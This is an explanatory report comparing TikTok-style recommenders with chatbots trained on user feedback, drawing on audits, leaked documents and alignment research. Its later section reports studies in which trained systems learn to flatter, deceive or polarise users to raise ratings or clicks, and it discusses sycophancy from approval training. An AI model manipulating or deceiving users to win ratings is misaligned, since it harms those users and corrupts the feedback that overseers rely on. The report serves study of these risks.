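# Personalised persuasion and user-feedback training in chatbots, compared with short-video recommenders

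## How feeds and chatbots adapt to one person

Short-video apps such as TikTok, Douyin (its Chinese counterpart) and YouTube Shorts play one clip after another. A recommender picks each clip. This is software that chooses which existing items to show a person, using records of how that person and others behaved. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI write new text in reply to what a user types. Both kinds of product now personalise their output, which means it changes with information about the individual user.

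Critics of short-video apps argue that the recommender identifies what each viewer cannot resist and shows more of it. Chatbots now store notes on their users, companies can give them personal data, and they are trained partly on users' ratings. Some researchers therefore expect chatbots to pose the same threat, along with the added threat that they could change people's opinions by tailoring arguments to each person. How far the comparison holds depends first on how each system adapts to its users.

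### The recommender loop

A feed repeatedly shows a clip, records what the viewer does, revises its estimate of that viewer and chooses the next clip.

According to TikTok's own introduction to its recommendation system, the software first retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. For each one, it predicts how likely the viewer is to respond in ways such as liking it, sharing it, commenting, finishing it, skipping it or marking it "Not Interested". It combines these predictions into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. Finally, it replaces videos that are too similar to each other, for instance because they use the same sound.

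Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance about Douyin, give a notation that makes the core of this easy to state. Let H be the viewer's history, a list of pairs (v, a) in which v is a video and a is what the viewer did with it. Let t be a candidate for the next slot. The model takes H and t and puts out ŷ(H, t), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that this viewer will finish t. Leaving aside the similarity check and other rules, the feed shows

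t* = the candidate t with the highest ŷ(H, t)

and when the viewer has reacted, the pair (t*, reaction) joins H. The Douyin system reads histories of up to 10,000 entries, and Guan and colleagues found that its predictions kept improving as they lengthened the history.

Finishing is only one response a company might care about. An internal TikTok document that leaked to The New York Times in 2021 contained a simplified scoring rule, which Gizmodo reprinted:

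score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability of a response from the viewer, E is the expected playing time, and each V is the value the company puts on that response. According to the same document, as reported by Inverse, TikTok had chosen to optimise for "retention" (whether a user comes back) and "time spent". Small gains on such measures matter a lot at this scale. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports live tests in which a new ranking model raised one retention measure by about 0.16%, or roughly a million extra daily users.

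A swipe is added to the viewer's history H at once, so the next prediction can use it. The swipe can also change the model's parameters. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that turns each logged action into a training example while the service is running and sends updated parameters to the live model every few minutes. Most of these parameters sit in large tables with a separate row for each user and each item. The system updates the rows affected by recent activity, including the viewer's own, and updates the network layers shared by all users less often.

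A feed relies heavily on other people's records, especially early on. If two viewers have engaged with the same two videos and one of them has also engaged with a third, TikTok explains, the system may predict that the other will too. This is partly why a feed can start with little information about a new user. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that TikTok begins with implicit signals such as how long someone watches, where older social networks began by asking whom the user wanted to follow. The feed also has to test for other interests. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) call a recommendation "exploitation" if it follows from the user's inferred interests or earlier actions and "exploration" if it tests whether the user might like something else. They estimate that 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand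 videos were exploitation.

The loop estimates behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to what a person wants. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about YouTube Shorts, notes that a long watch can reflect enjoyment or passive viewing, and that a short one can mean dislike or quick satisfaction. The paper's model first predicts how much a person would watch anyway, given the clip's length, the session and the user's general habits, and treats only the difference between actual and predicted watching as a sign of preference. It then separates how much the person watched, whether they responded actively, and whether that response was positive or negative. In an A/B test, a trial in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product, the new model raised the company's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. A recommender can therefore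 optimise for something other than raw watch time, but it still needs a target that can be computed from logs and the occasional survey.

### Weights, context and memory

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network with a very large number of fixed numerical weights. The network takes in a text and puts out probabilities for the next fragment of text. The software draws a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Everything the network takes in for a given reply is its context: the conversation so far, standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), and any information about the user that the software has added. In symbols, the chatbot samples a reply y from

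π(y | x, m)

where x is the conversation, m is what the system holds about the user, and π, the "policy", is the set of probabilities that the weights produce. Everyone on the same version of a model shares the same weights. If m is empty, two people who type the same words draw from the same distribution and differ only by chance.

Most chatbot personalisation works by changing the information about the user that the model receives when it runs. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, that the model sees no information about the particular user during training, but that in use, such information can make its replies tailored rather than generic. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a survey of techniques from the Center for Democracy & Technology, compare long-term memory to a filing cabinet. The software stores chat logs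 or summaries and later gives the model the relevant ones, without changing the model itself.

Memory here means stored notes or summaries of past conversations that the software adds to the chatbot's input in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 with "saved memories", which the model wrote down during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 the company added a background process that summarises past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also revises the summaries as time passes, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. In one of the company's examples, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". With memory, the chatbot names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a compatible part, instead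 of giving a general checklist.

The second route is to put personal data into the prompt from a source other than past chats, such as a profile form, a search history or a shop's purchase records. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two routes in a study of 992 participants, who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, the system prompt contained a growing summary of the earlier sessions. For another, it contained a "persona" that a language model had written from a long intake survey, turning questionnaire scores into phrases like "likes mental challenges". A control group got neither. Sampson and Bogen describe a variant called user modelling, which is closer to the recommender. A separate model compresses a person's behaviour into a profile, and the software passes that profile to the chatbot along with the prompt. They warn that it can be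 hard to tell which characteristics such a profile has captured.

Both routes supply information about a person but no goal regarding that person. The feed's rule searches for whatever gets the highest predicted response from this viewer, while π(y | x, m) contains no such search. A note that the user is lonely may lead to a kinder reply, a manipulative one or no difference at all. The effect depends on the habits the model acquired in training, which is why the third route is important.

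### Post-training on users' ratings

A new language model has only learned to predict text. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules, and whether users like the answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can contribute to the last of these.

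Clicks are too rare to score every response, so developers train a second model to predict them. Meta described its procedure in unusual detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the "Love Reaction", a heart emoji that users of Meta AI attach to about one message in a thousand. They assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, well above the natural rate, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one. They trained three versions of the chatbot, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

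This is pooled optimisation, in which one shared model is trained on feedback from all users together. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate what pooling loses. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to a subjective question and 49% prefer B. A system that cannot tell people apart does best by always giving A, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. In general, let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers A, and let E be the average over users. Choosing one answer for everybody satisfies users a share max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of the time. Choosing separately for each user raises that share to E[max(z, 1 − z)], or leaves it unchanged. If each person in the 51/49 case always prefers the same answer, the two figures are 0.51 and 1. If every user were equally torn, with z = 0.51, both would be 0.51 and knowing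 the user would gain nothing, because the benefit comes entirely from disagreement between people.

Pooling also discards how much each person stands to gain or lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method of fitting a reward to users' comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. If nine users in ten slightly prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one and always pick it, while the tenth always picks the blunt one, the flattering answer wins nine comparisons in ten. It ranks higher even if flattery harms the tenth user badly.

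Per-user optimisation adjusts a system's behaviour to maximise each person's own measured response. A recommender does this whenever it picks a clip, even though it has learned from everyone's data. For chatbots, the method exists in research. Barreto and colleagues learn general features of answers from many raters, freeze them, and then fit only a short list of coefficients for a new user, using a few examples of that user's choices. This gives a personal reward r_u(x, y) in place of a common r(x, y). Such a reward can be used without retraining the chatbot. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that a developer can use it for best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts several replies and the software sends the one with the highest score. A chatbot run that way would come very close to a feed that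 selects from its own drafts. Sampson and Bogen, writing in May 2025, found that companies mostly fine-tuned models for groups of users or fields of work, and they called fine-tuning on a single account's history "conceivable".

A pooled model can still treat users differently because its replies depend on x and m. Training can therefore teach it to use a behaviour with the kinds of user who reward that behaviour.

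| | Short-video feed | Chatbot with memory and pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal used | Watch time, finishes, skips, likes and follows, from this viewer and from others | For a reply: the user's words and stored notes. For training: ratings from many users, alongside other reward signals |
| Speed of updating | History grows with every clip; model parameters can follow within minutes | Context grows with every message; notes change during or after conversations; weights change only with a new version (OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year to May 2025) |
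| Who is optimised for | This viewer | The user population as a whole |
| Output | An item from an existing stock | Newly written text |
| Measured goal | Mostly watch time, interactions and return; sometimes surveyed enjoyment | Correctness, helpfulness, safety and approval in training; ratings and usage in tests before release |

A feed can show a frightening clip only if somebody has already made one, while a chatbot can write a new sentence about the user's own fears. But the feed can base its predictions on millions of past viewings of each popular clip, and a newly written reply has no such record.

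### Persuasion, approval and engagement

Discussions of manipulative chatbots often conflate three goals: persuasion towards a set position, approval and engagement. Persuasion towards a set position has a target that somebody has chosen, such as support for a policy or the purchase of a product. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasion effect is the average change in agreement that a message or conversation causes. Approval is a user's expressed liking for a response, given through a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. Engagement is how much and how often people use the product, including time spent, length of conversation and rate of return.

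Every use of an app produces engagement data. Approval data are sparse, as Meta's one heart per thousand messages suggests. A change of mind is not recorded unless someone asks about it or observes an act that follows from it, such as a purchase. A company can therefore run an automatic loop on engagement with data it already has, but someone must build a way to measure persuasion before a loop can run on it.

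Training a chatbot toward one goal also does not necessarily advance another. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlated with engagement. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The most strongly trained version got 28% more hearts in a live A/B test. But it also put "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training for hearts encouraged goodbyes as well as pleasantness. The correlation between hearts and engagement across users was a poor guide to what would happen when training pushed hard on hearts alone.

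The opposite, engagement without approval, is familiar from feeds. Chang and colleagues mention the viewer who watches a video and then presses the dislike button.

Persuading users and winning their approval can be conflicting goals. People often like to hear that they are right, so training for approval can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy may entrench a belief, but it will not move the user to a position someone else chose in advance, and a model that argues for such a position risks a thumbs-down. In the studies that Akbulut and colleagues review, one experiment found that tailoring political arguments to the individual had only a small effect on persuasion, while another found that users preferred replies from models fine-tuned on user preference data to replies from models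 without personalisation. These findings are compatible because whether users like a tailored reply does not establish whether it persuades them, or vice versa.

A company can also optimise a single product for different goals at different stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta runs an A/B test on each update of a chatbot and judges it first on engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is an average over everyone in the test group, and depth is the average amount of use among those who used the chatbot at all. A company could train a chatbot for approval and then release only the versions that people use more. That selection would slowly optimise the chatbot for engagement across users as a group, whatever reward signals were used in training.

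### One person in both systems

Ruth, an invented user, is a nurse on night shifts who has begun to sleep badly. She installs a short-video app and skips the screen that asks for her interests, so she gets a general selection of popular clips, as TikTok (2023) describes for newcomers who skip this step. She swipes past a dance and a football goal, but finishes and replays a clip claiming that poor sleepers lose their memory young. Before this, the model might have put her chance of finishing a clip of that sort at 0.30, against 0.40 for a recipe. Once the replay is added to H, the figures might become 0.55 and 0.38, and the next clip is about sleep and dementia. Ruth has a susceptibility, a trait or state that makes her respond strongly to some kind of content whether or not it serves her. No one has labelled her as anxious, and the system represents her susceptibility only as a high predicted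 response. If she never taps anything, the ranking model has little evidence to distinguish dread from interest.

Ruth also asks a chatbot whether bad sleep causes dementia. On the first evening m is empty, so she gets roughly the same answer as anyone else who asks that question. When she adds that she is frightened, that sentence becomes part of x, and the next reply can be gentler. Afterwards the memory system stores a note that she works nights and worries about her sleep. A week later she asks for dinner ideas, and the reply suggests meals light enough to eat before a morning bedtime. The note about her night shifts comes from a single remark and is stored in plain words that Ruth can look up and delete.

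When a chatbot user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that told her not to worry, her rating does not change the model weights that produce her next reply. If the company trains on ratings, it combines hers with those of all the other users, and a later version of the model may be slightly more reassuring to everyone, including people who ought to see a doctor.

Now suppose a supplement maker runs the chatbot and has instructed it, in the system prompt, to persuade users to buy magnesium. The chatbot could then use the stored note about Ruth's fear to microtarget her. To find out whether using the note works, the company would have to ask her opinion of magnesium before and after the pitch, or track what she buys, and compare her with people who got the same pitch without the note.

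## How quickly short-video feeds learn what holds a viewer

TikTok has a reputation for learning a new user's tastes within hours or even minutes. Outside researchers have tested this mainly through audits, in which they examine real people's viewing records or the videos shown to automated accounts that follow a script. ByteDance's engineering papers and internal TikTok documents from a lawsuit in Kentucky add some detail. This evidence supports the claim that a feed can quickly detect a strong interest, but gives much less support to the claim that it identifies a person's weaknesses.

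### Updating within minutes

ByteDance built Monolith, its system for retraining a recommender while it runs, to keep up with users' changing interests. Liu and colleagues explain that these interests can shift from one minute to the next, so a model trained on older behaviour gets worse at predicting what a user will do now.

The full model is several terabytes, so Monolith sends only the user and item rows that have changed. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. ByteDance updates the shared network layers once a day.

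Liu and colleagues also measured how much this speed helps. Using a public set of advertising clicks, they varied how often the prediction model received new parameters. They scored each version by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one. A model that did not learn from new clicks scored about 79.4%, compared with 79.66% for updates every five hours, 79.78% for every hour and 79.80% for every thirty minutes. Updating every five hours therefore gave most of the gain. A live A/B test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models found much larger improvements, of 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

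Both tests involved adverts, and the paper names BytePlus Recommend, not TikTok, as the product that uses Monolith. The paper shows that ByteDance can update a large recommender within minutes, but finding out how soon a feed learns what holds a particular person requires looking at feeds.

### What real viewing records show

Vombatkere and colleagues had data from 347 TikTok users who had requested their records under European privacy law and donated them. They analysed the first thousand videos for each of the 220 users who had watched at least that many. They counted a video as exploiting a known interest if it matched the user's earlier activity in any of seven ways. For example, a video matched if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the user had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end.

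Some matches occur by chance because many videos carry the same popular hashtags. The researchers therefore shuffled videos between users and found that about 20% still matched. In the real feeds, a little over half matched for most of the thousand videos. After allowing for chance matches, the researchers estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos exploited known interests.

The share of matches rose at first and was roughly level after the first hundred videos. This fits the idea that the feed learns fast, but part of the rise comes from the method, because a user's tenth video has only nine earlier ones to match, while the hundredth has a full window of 50. The study labels the videos without a match "exploration". Some were presumably tests of new interests, but others may have suited the user in ways that hashtags do not capture.

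To find out what drives personalisation, the researchers compared the 40 users with the highest share of matches with the 40 who had the lowest. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and followed the accounts behind 30% of them, compared with 3% and 2% in the second group. The groups differed less in how much they watched, averaging 93% and 84% of a video's length. Both groups skipped about a tenth of their videos within one second, so even a highly personalised feed fairly often shows videos that don't hold the viewer.

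Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows matter most for personalisation. However, their definition of a match included links to liked videos and followed accounts. When someone likes many videos, later videos have more chances to match, so the feed would look more personalised even if TikTok ignored likes. An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what each account does.

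### Experiments with automated accounts

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) reports such an experiment, run in the summer of 2021. The researchers used pairs of bots, programs that operate an account automatically. One bot in each pair performed an action such as liking certain posts, while the other only scrolled past the same number of posts. Even identical bots see somewhat different feeds, so the researchers looked for differences larger than that. Following an account had the strongest effect, ahead of liking posts and watching some for longer. An earlier Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Vombatkere and colleagues, used over 100 bots and found that watch time alone had a strong effect.

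In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent five months trying to repeat two earlier studies, one by Boeker and Urman and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code did not work. TikTok had also changed its website and showed many more adverts and livestreams. They also found flaws in the earlier designs, such as bots that watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than other videos.

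The new bots watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, in January and February 2025. This time watching had the strongest effect. The share of videos on a bot's assigned interests rose clearly when the bot watched each such video four times, but watching less than the full length had little effect. About 36% of the videos carried a hashtag from the bots' list of interests. Mosnar and colleagues consider this similar to the earlier estimate of 30% to 50%, but the list included tags as common as "love" and "fun", so some of these videos would have appeared anyway.

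The new ranking of signals may mean that TikTok changed its recommender between the studies, or that the recommender never received the likes and follows that the experiment was meant to test. When the team requested the bots' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that people used only through the website had the same gap.

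The choice of measure also affected the results. Mosnar and colleagues compared bots in the United States with bots in other countries. The feeds barely resembled each other when they measured the proportion of hashtags two videos shared, but most pairs of videos matched when they counted any shared hashtag, or part of one, as a match. Researchers therefore cannot safely say which signal matters most on TikTok today. The finding that has held up best is that watching alone, without liking or following, can change what the feed shows.

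### Fifteen days with polarising interests

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) followed 68 bots, most of them for 15 days. Each bot simulated a user interested in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and nearly all of these simulated users favoured one side. A language model judged from each video's description and audio transcript whether it would interest the user. Each bot first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that matched the user's interests. After a day's pause, it used the feed for up to about an hour a day, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that matched and skipping the others after a second or two.

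Thirty-two of the bots started with cooking videos as well as their polarising topic. Videos on one of their two interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Another 32 started with the polarising topic alone and watched cooking videos only when the feed offered them. Their feeds developed very differently depending on the topic, even though all the bots followed the same script:

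| Topic (eight bots each) | Videos on the topic over 15 days | How the feed developed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics rose to 60–80% of the feed after the first day and stayed high |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few videos early on, then mostly cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost nothing on the topic, then mostly cooking |

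The politics result is the clearest sign of speed in any of these audits. After a few dozen videos and an hour or two in the feed, one subject made up most of what a bot saw. The feed still kept testing other material. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of videos that suited the politics bots fell to about 20% before recovering.

The results for the other topics show that a feed does not amplify every interest a viewer expresses. Popularity probably does not fully explain the differences, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times. TikTok may deliberately hold back subjects that attract misinformation. While preparing the study, the researchers found that TikTok's search function often marked climate queries as unavailable. The lack of climate videos also reinforces itself, because eight bots that saw only six between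 them in 15 days had few chances to express their interest in the climate.

The politics bots that started on one side kept seeing mostly videos from that side. Four other bots watched both sides equally and received mainly videos opposed to Donald Trump and the American right, which Pecher and colleagues think may reflect events in the United States at the time. They classified videos by side and not by how extreme they were, so their results cannot show whether the videos grew more radical. The bots also gave unusually consistent signals, whereas a real person who cares about politics will sometimes skip a political video out of boredom.

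### The figure of 260 videos

The best-known number about TikTok's speed comes from an October 2024 lawsuit that accused the company of designing its app to induce compulsive use among children and teenagers (Kentucky Attorney General, 2024). The state had blacked out the passages based on TikTok's internal documents, but *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that Kentucky Public Radio copied the hidden text and pasted it elsewhere. A judge then sealed the complaint.

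MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* reprints the state's allegation that TikTok knows it takes 260 videos to hook an average user. The state adds that videos can be as short as 8 seconds and concludes that "in under 35 minutes, an average user is likely to become addicted".

The calculation is 260 × 8 = 2,080 seconds, or 34 minutes and 40 seconds. It works only if every video lasts 8 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take two hours and ten minutes, and at a minute each, four hours and twenty minutes. A viewer who swipes away from most clips could also get through 260 of them in 35 minutes, but most of the record would then be rejections.

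The number also measures user retention rather than addiction. According to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, it comes from internal presentations on how to keep more users. TikTok said users reached the "habit moment" when they had watched at least 260 videos in their first week with an account, or about 37 a day. News accounts of the complaint do not explain how the company chose this threshold. If analysts compared new users who stayed with those who left, the people who passed 260 may have been those who liked the app from the start. In that case, getting a less interested user to watch 260 videos would not necessarily create a habit.

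In Vombatkere and colleagues' data, the share of personalised videos had levelled off well before the 260th video, so the habit moment is not a measure of how long the recommender needs to learn what a person responds to.

The documents also describe test accounts that TikTok employees ran to see how soon a feed would fill with bleak material. One employee reported following several accounts devoted to pain and sadness and reaching a "negative" filter bubble in 20 minutes. The company defined a filter bubble as a feed so personalised that users see only information and opinions that confirm their own. According to another document, which Allyn and colleagues quote, users are in such bubbles "after 30 minutes of use in one sitting". These figures fit the politics result in Pecher and colleagues' audit. However, the employee had signalled an interest by following the accounts, so the test does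 not show how long the feed would take to detect that interest from watching alone.

TikTok denies liability. Its spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards such as removing suspected underage users' accounts, limiting screen time by default and making under-16s' accounts private by default. The case is still in progress. The Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) allowed it to proceed, but at that stage the judge was legally required to assume that the state's factual claims were true.

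### An interest or a weakness

The recommender's prediction, ŷ(H, t), estimates only how likely a viewer is to finish a clip. Suppose a horror fan and an anxious person have both watched the same twenty frightening videos to the end. If the rest of their records also match, they have the same history H, and the model predicts the same behaviour for both, even though the first viewer has an interest in such videos and the second a susceptibility to them. Critics often infer that a feed finds people's weak points because it learns what holds them, but the prediction doesn't distinguish a weak point from an interest.

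A feed can therefore harm someone without identifying a weakness as such. If an anxious person keeps watching frightening clips, the feed will keep supplying them, provided that the company's other rules permit it. But the feed cannot specifically target people who will watch against their own interests unless it has information that distinguishes them from other viewers, which might come from surveys of whether people enjoyed what they watched.

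The bot audits cannot show how far feeds single out vulnerable people, because bots have no vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal's bots that lingered on videos about depression often received many more of them. This shows that a feed responds to lingering, but not that it treats a depressed viewer differently from a psychology student with the same viewing habits. In the TikTok employee's test, the feed likewise responded to a pretended interest. The employee was in high spirits at the time but wrote that the dense run of negative videos brought on sadness.

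The strongest evidence about susceptibility in the Kentucky documents concerns young people as a group. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, an internal research group called TikTank wrote that younger users are especially sensitive to social rewards and "have minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". According to another document, daily users under 18 spent 106 minutes a day on the app, 25% more than adults. TikTank also noted surveys in which users said they spent too much time on TikTok. The surveys come closest to separating what people watch from what they want, although they cover total time rather than particular videos.

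TikTok also tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. The Associated Press reports that their average daily use fell only from 108.5 to 107 minutes. These figures don't show whether many of them were unable to stop, as the state's case would suggest, or were enjoying themselves and saw no reason to.

These documents indicate that employees knew, from surveys and psychological research, that many young users struggle to limit their viewing. They do not show that the recommender identified those users, or the kind of video each found hardest to resist. Researchers could test for this by asking people about a specific difficulty, such as an eating disorder, and having them donate their viewing records. They could then compare how quickly related videos fill the feeds of people who have the difficulty and people who are merely curious about it, and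 ask both groups which videos they wish they had not seen.

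## Four views on whether the threat carries over to chatbots

Researchers and developers disagree about what happens when a chatbot replaces the feed. Some expect chatbots to learn to exploit individual users, for the same reason they fear recommenders will. Others doubt that tailoring an argument to a person makes it much more convincing. Still others worry that a single model will flatter everybody. Many chatbot developers see adapting to the user as mainly a benefit. These views partly concern different things, such as persuasion and approval, so a person can hold more than one of them.

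### Training rewards a system for changing its users

The argument that the threat carries over has three premises. First, training makes a behaviour more common if the behaviour raises the reward signal, regardless of how it does so. Second, when the reward depends on a person's response, a system can raise it by serving the person better or by changing the person, for instance by flattering them or giving them a false belief. Third, a conversation gives a chatbot a lot of information about which changes would work on which people.

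Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They write that any system trained to maximise a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal. They also compare chatbots with recommenders, which learn from repeated rounds of deployment and retraining, or from simulated users. Chatbot developers can use both methods and have similar commercial reasons to maximise user satisfaction. The theory behind this comparison comes from earlier work on recommenders.

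*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) supplied much of the vocabulary. Its example is a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In the paper's sense, an incentive exists whenever a behaviour would raise the score, whether or not the system wants anything. The incentive is "revealed" if the learning procedure would pick up that behaviour given unlimited training, and "hidden" if it would not.

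To test what reveals an incentive, they had a program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperating or defecting, against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point at once and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should defect, and with a basic learning algorithm it almost always did. They then added an outer loop, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, even though the rewards and the short-sighted procedure inside each learner had not changed.

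A simulated toy news recommender behaved similarly. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected how often users of that type came back. Recommenders with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately and shifted users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built this influence into the simulation, so it cannot show how far real people shift, but it does show that a change in the training procedure alone can bring out behaviour the designers never meant to reward. Companies that select chatbot versions by how much people use them, as Meta does with one of its chatbots, have something like an outer loop.

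The simple feed rule shows whichever clip has the highest ŷ(H, t), so it takes only the next clip into account. Some recommenders instead use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that such a system gets more engagement by moving people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. More content may exist for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one.

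Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, comparing each recommender with a baseline of "natural shifts", meaning how preferences would drift if the recommendations were random. The long-horizon recommender drove the whole group's preferences towards one spot. A short-horizon recommender, which considered only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted shifts, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for departing from natural shifts. They concede that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind happens in practice.

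Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how a recommender could tamper with its users. A recommendation changes the user's opinions, the changed opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if a system could raise its expected reward this way. A system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations could not change users. The second definition is stricter, because a system may have the opportunity to tamper and never learn to use it.

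Their simulation gave a recommender thirty chances to offer a user left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles. A "strong left" user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Following research on polarisation, the simulation made partisans more partisan whenever they saw an article from the other side. This raised their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to as much as 75%. The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then showed a left-wing user mostly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half it offered left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because it could not usefully shift their views.

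A much cruder rule got about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because their system settled on polarising people every time it was retrained, even though a mostly harmless strategy did about as well. The result can also be read as reassuring, since a company that gave up tampering would lose little. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstracted. It shows that a learning algorithm will find a way to influence users if one exists, but not how strongly real users can be influenced.

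Conversation might make the threat worse. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who click on the same articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends are in the pictures. Their clicks don't show this difference, but a chatbot user may explain the reason. Williams and colleagues are particularly concerned about gameable users, who can be led to give good ratings by harmful means such as flattery or deception. They report that chatbots in simulations learned to recognise such users and treat them differently.

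The main objection is that developers mostly train chatbots on ratings of short exchanges. A strategy that annoys users for a while to make them more profitable later cannot develop if the training never looks that far ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, accept part of this. If some form of influence takes N steps, a system that plans over fewer than N steps cannot learn it. Influence may also cost too much at first. In their example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob hates the first item, which scores −100. Once converted, he scores each further item at +100. After H steps the total is

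−100 + 100(H − 1)

which rises above zero only at the third step. More generally, they prove for a simple class of cases that if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the user.

However, shortening the horizon does not remove every such incentive. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so systems with short horizons favour it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A further problem with chatbots is that people judge a reply after reading it, so the reply can influence their judgement. If Bob scores the reply after it has converted him, the chatbot has an incentive to convert him even with a horizon of a single step.

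This answer works for flattery, false reassurance and concealed mistakes, all of which can earn a good rating within one exchange. It works less well for the slow reshaping of a person's tastes that critics of feeds worry about. A chatbot company would cause that only if it trained over long periods or selected versions by how much people use them.

The five papers also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan co-wrote three of them, and Kasirzadeh and Evans thank Carroll for comments. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, although the validity of the proofs and simulations doesn't depend on who wrote them.

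 Their agreement therefore counts for less than five independent findings would, although the proofs and simulations stand on their own.

### People respond alike, so tailoring adds little

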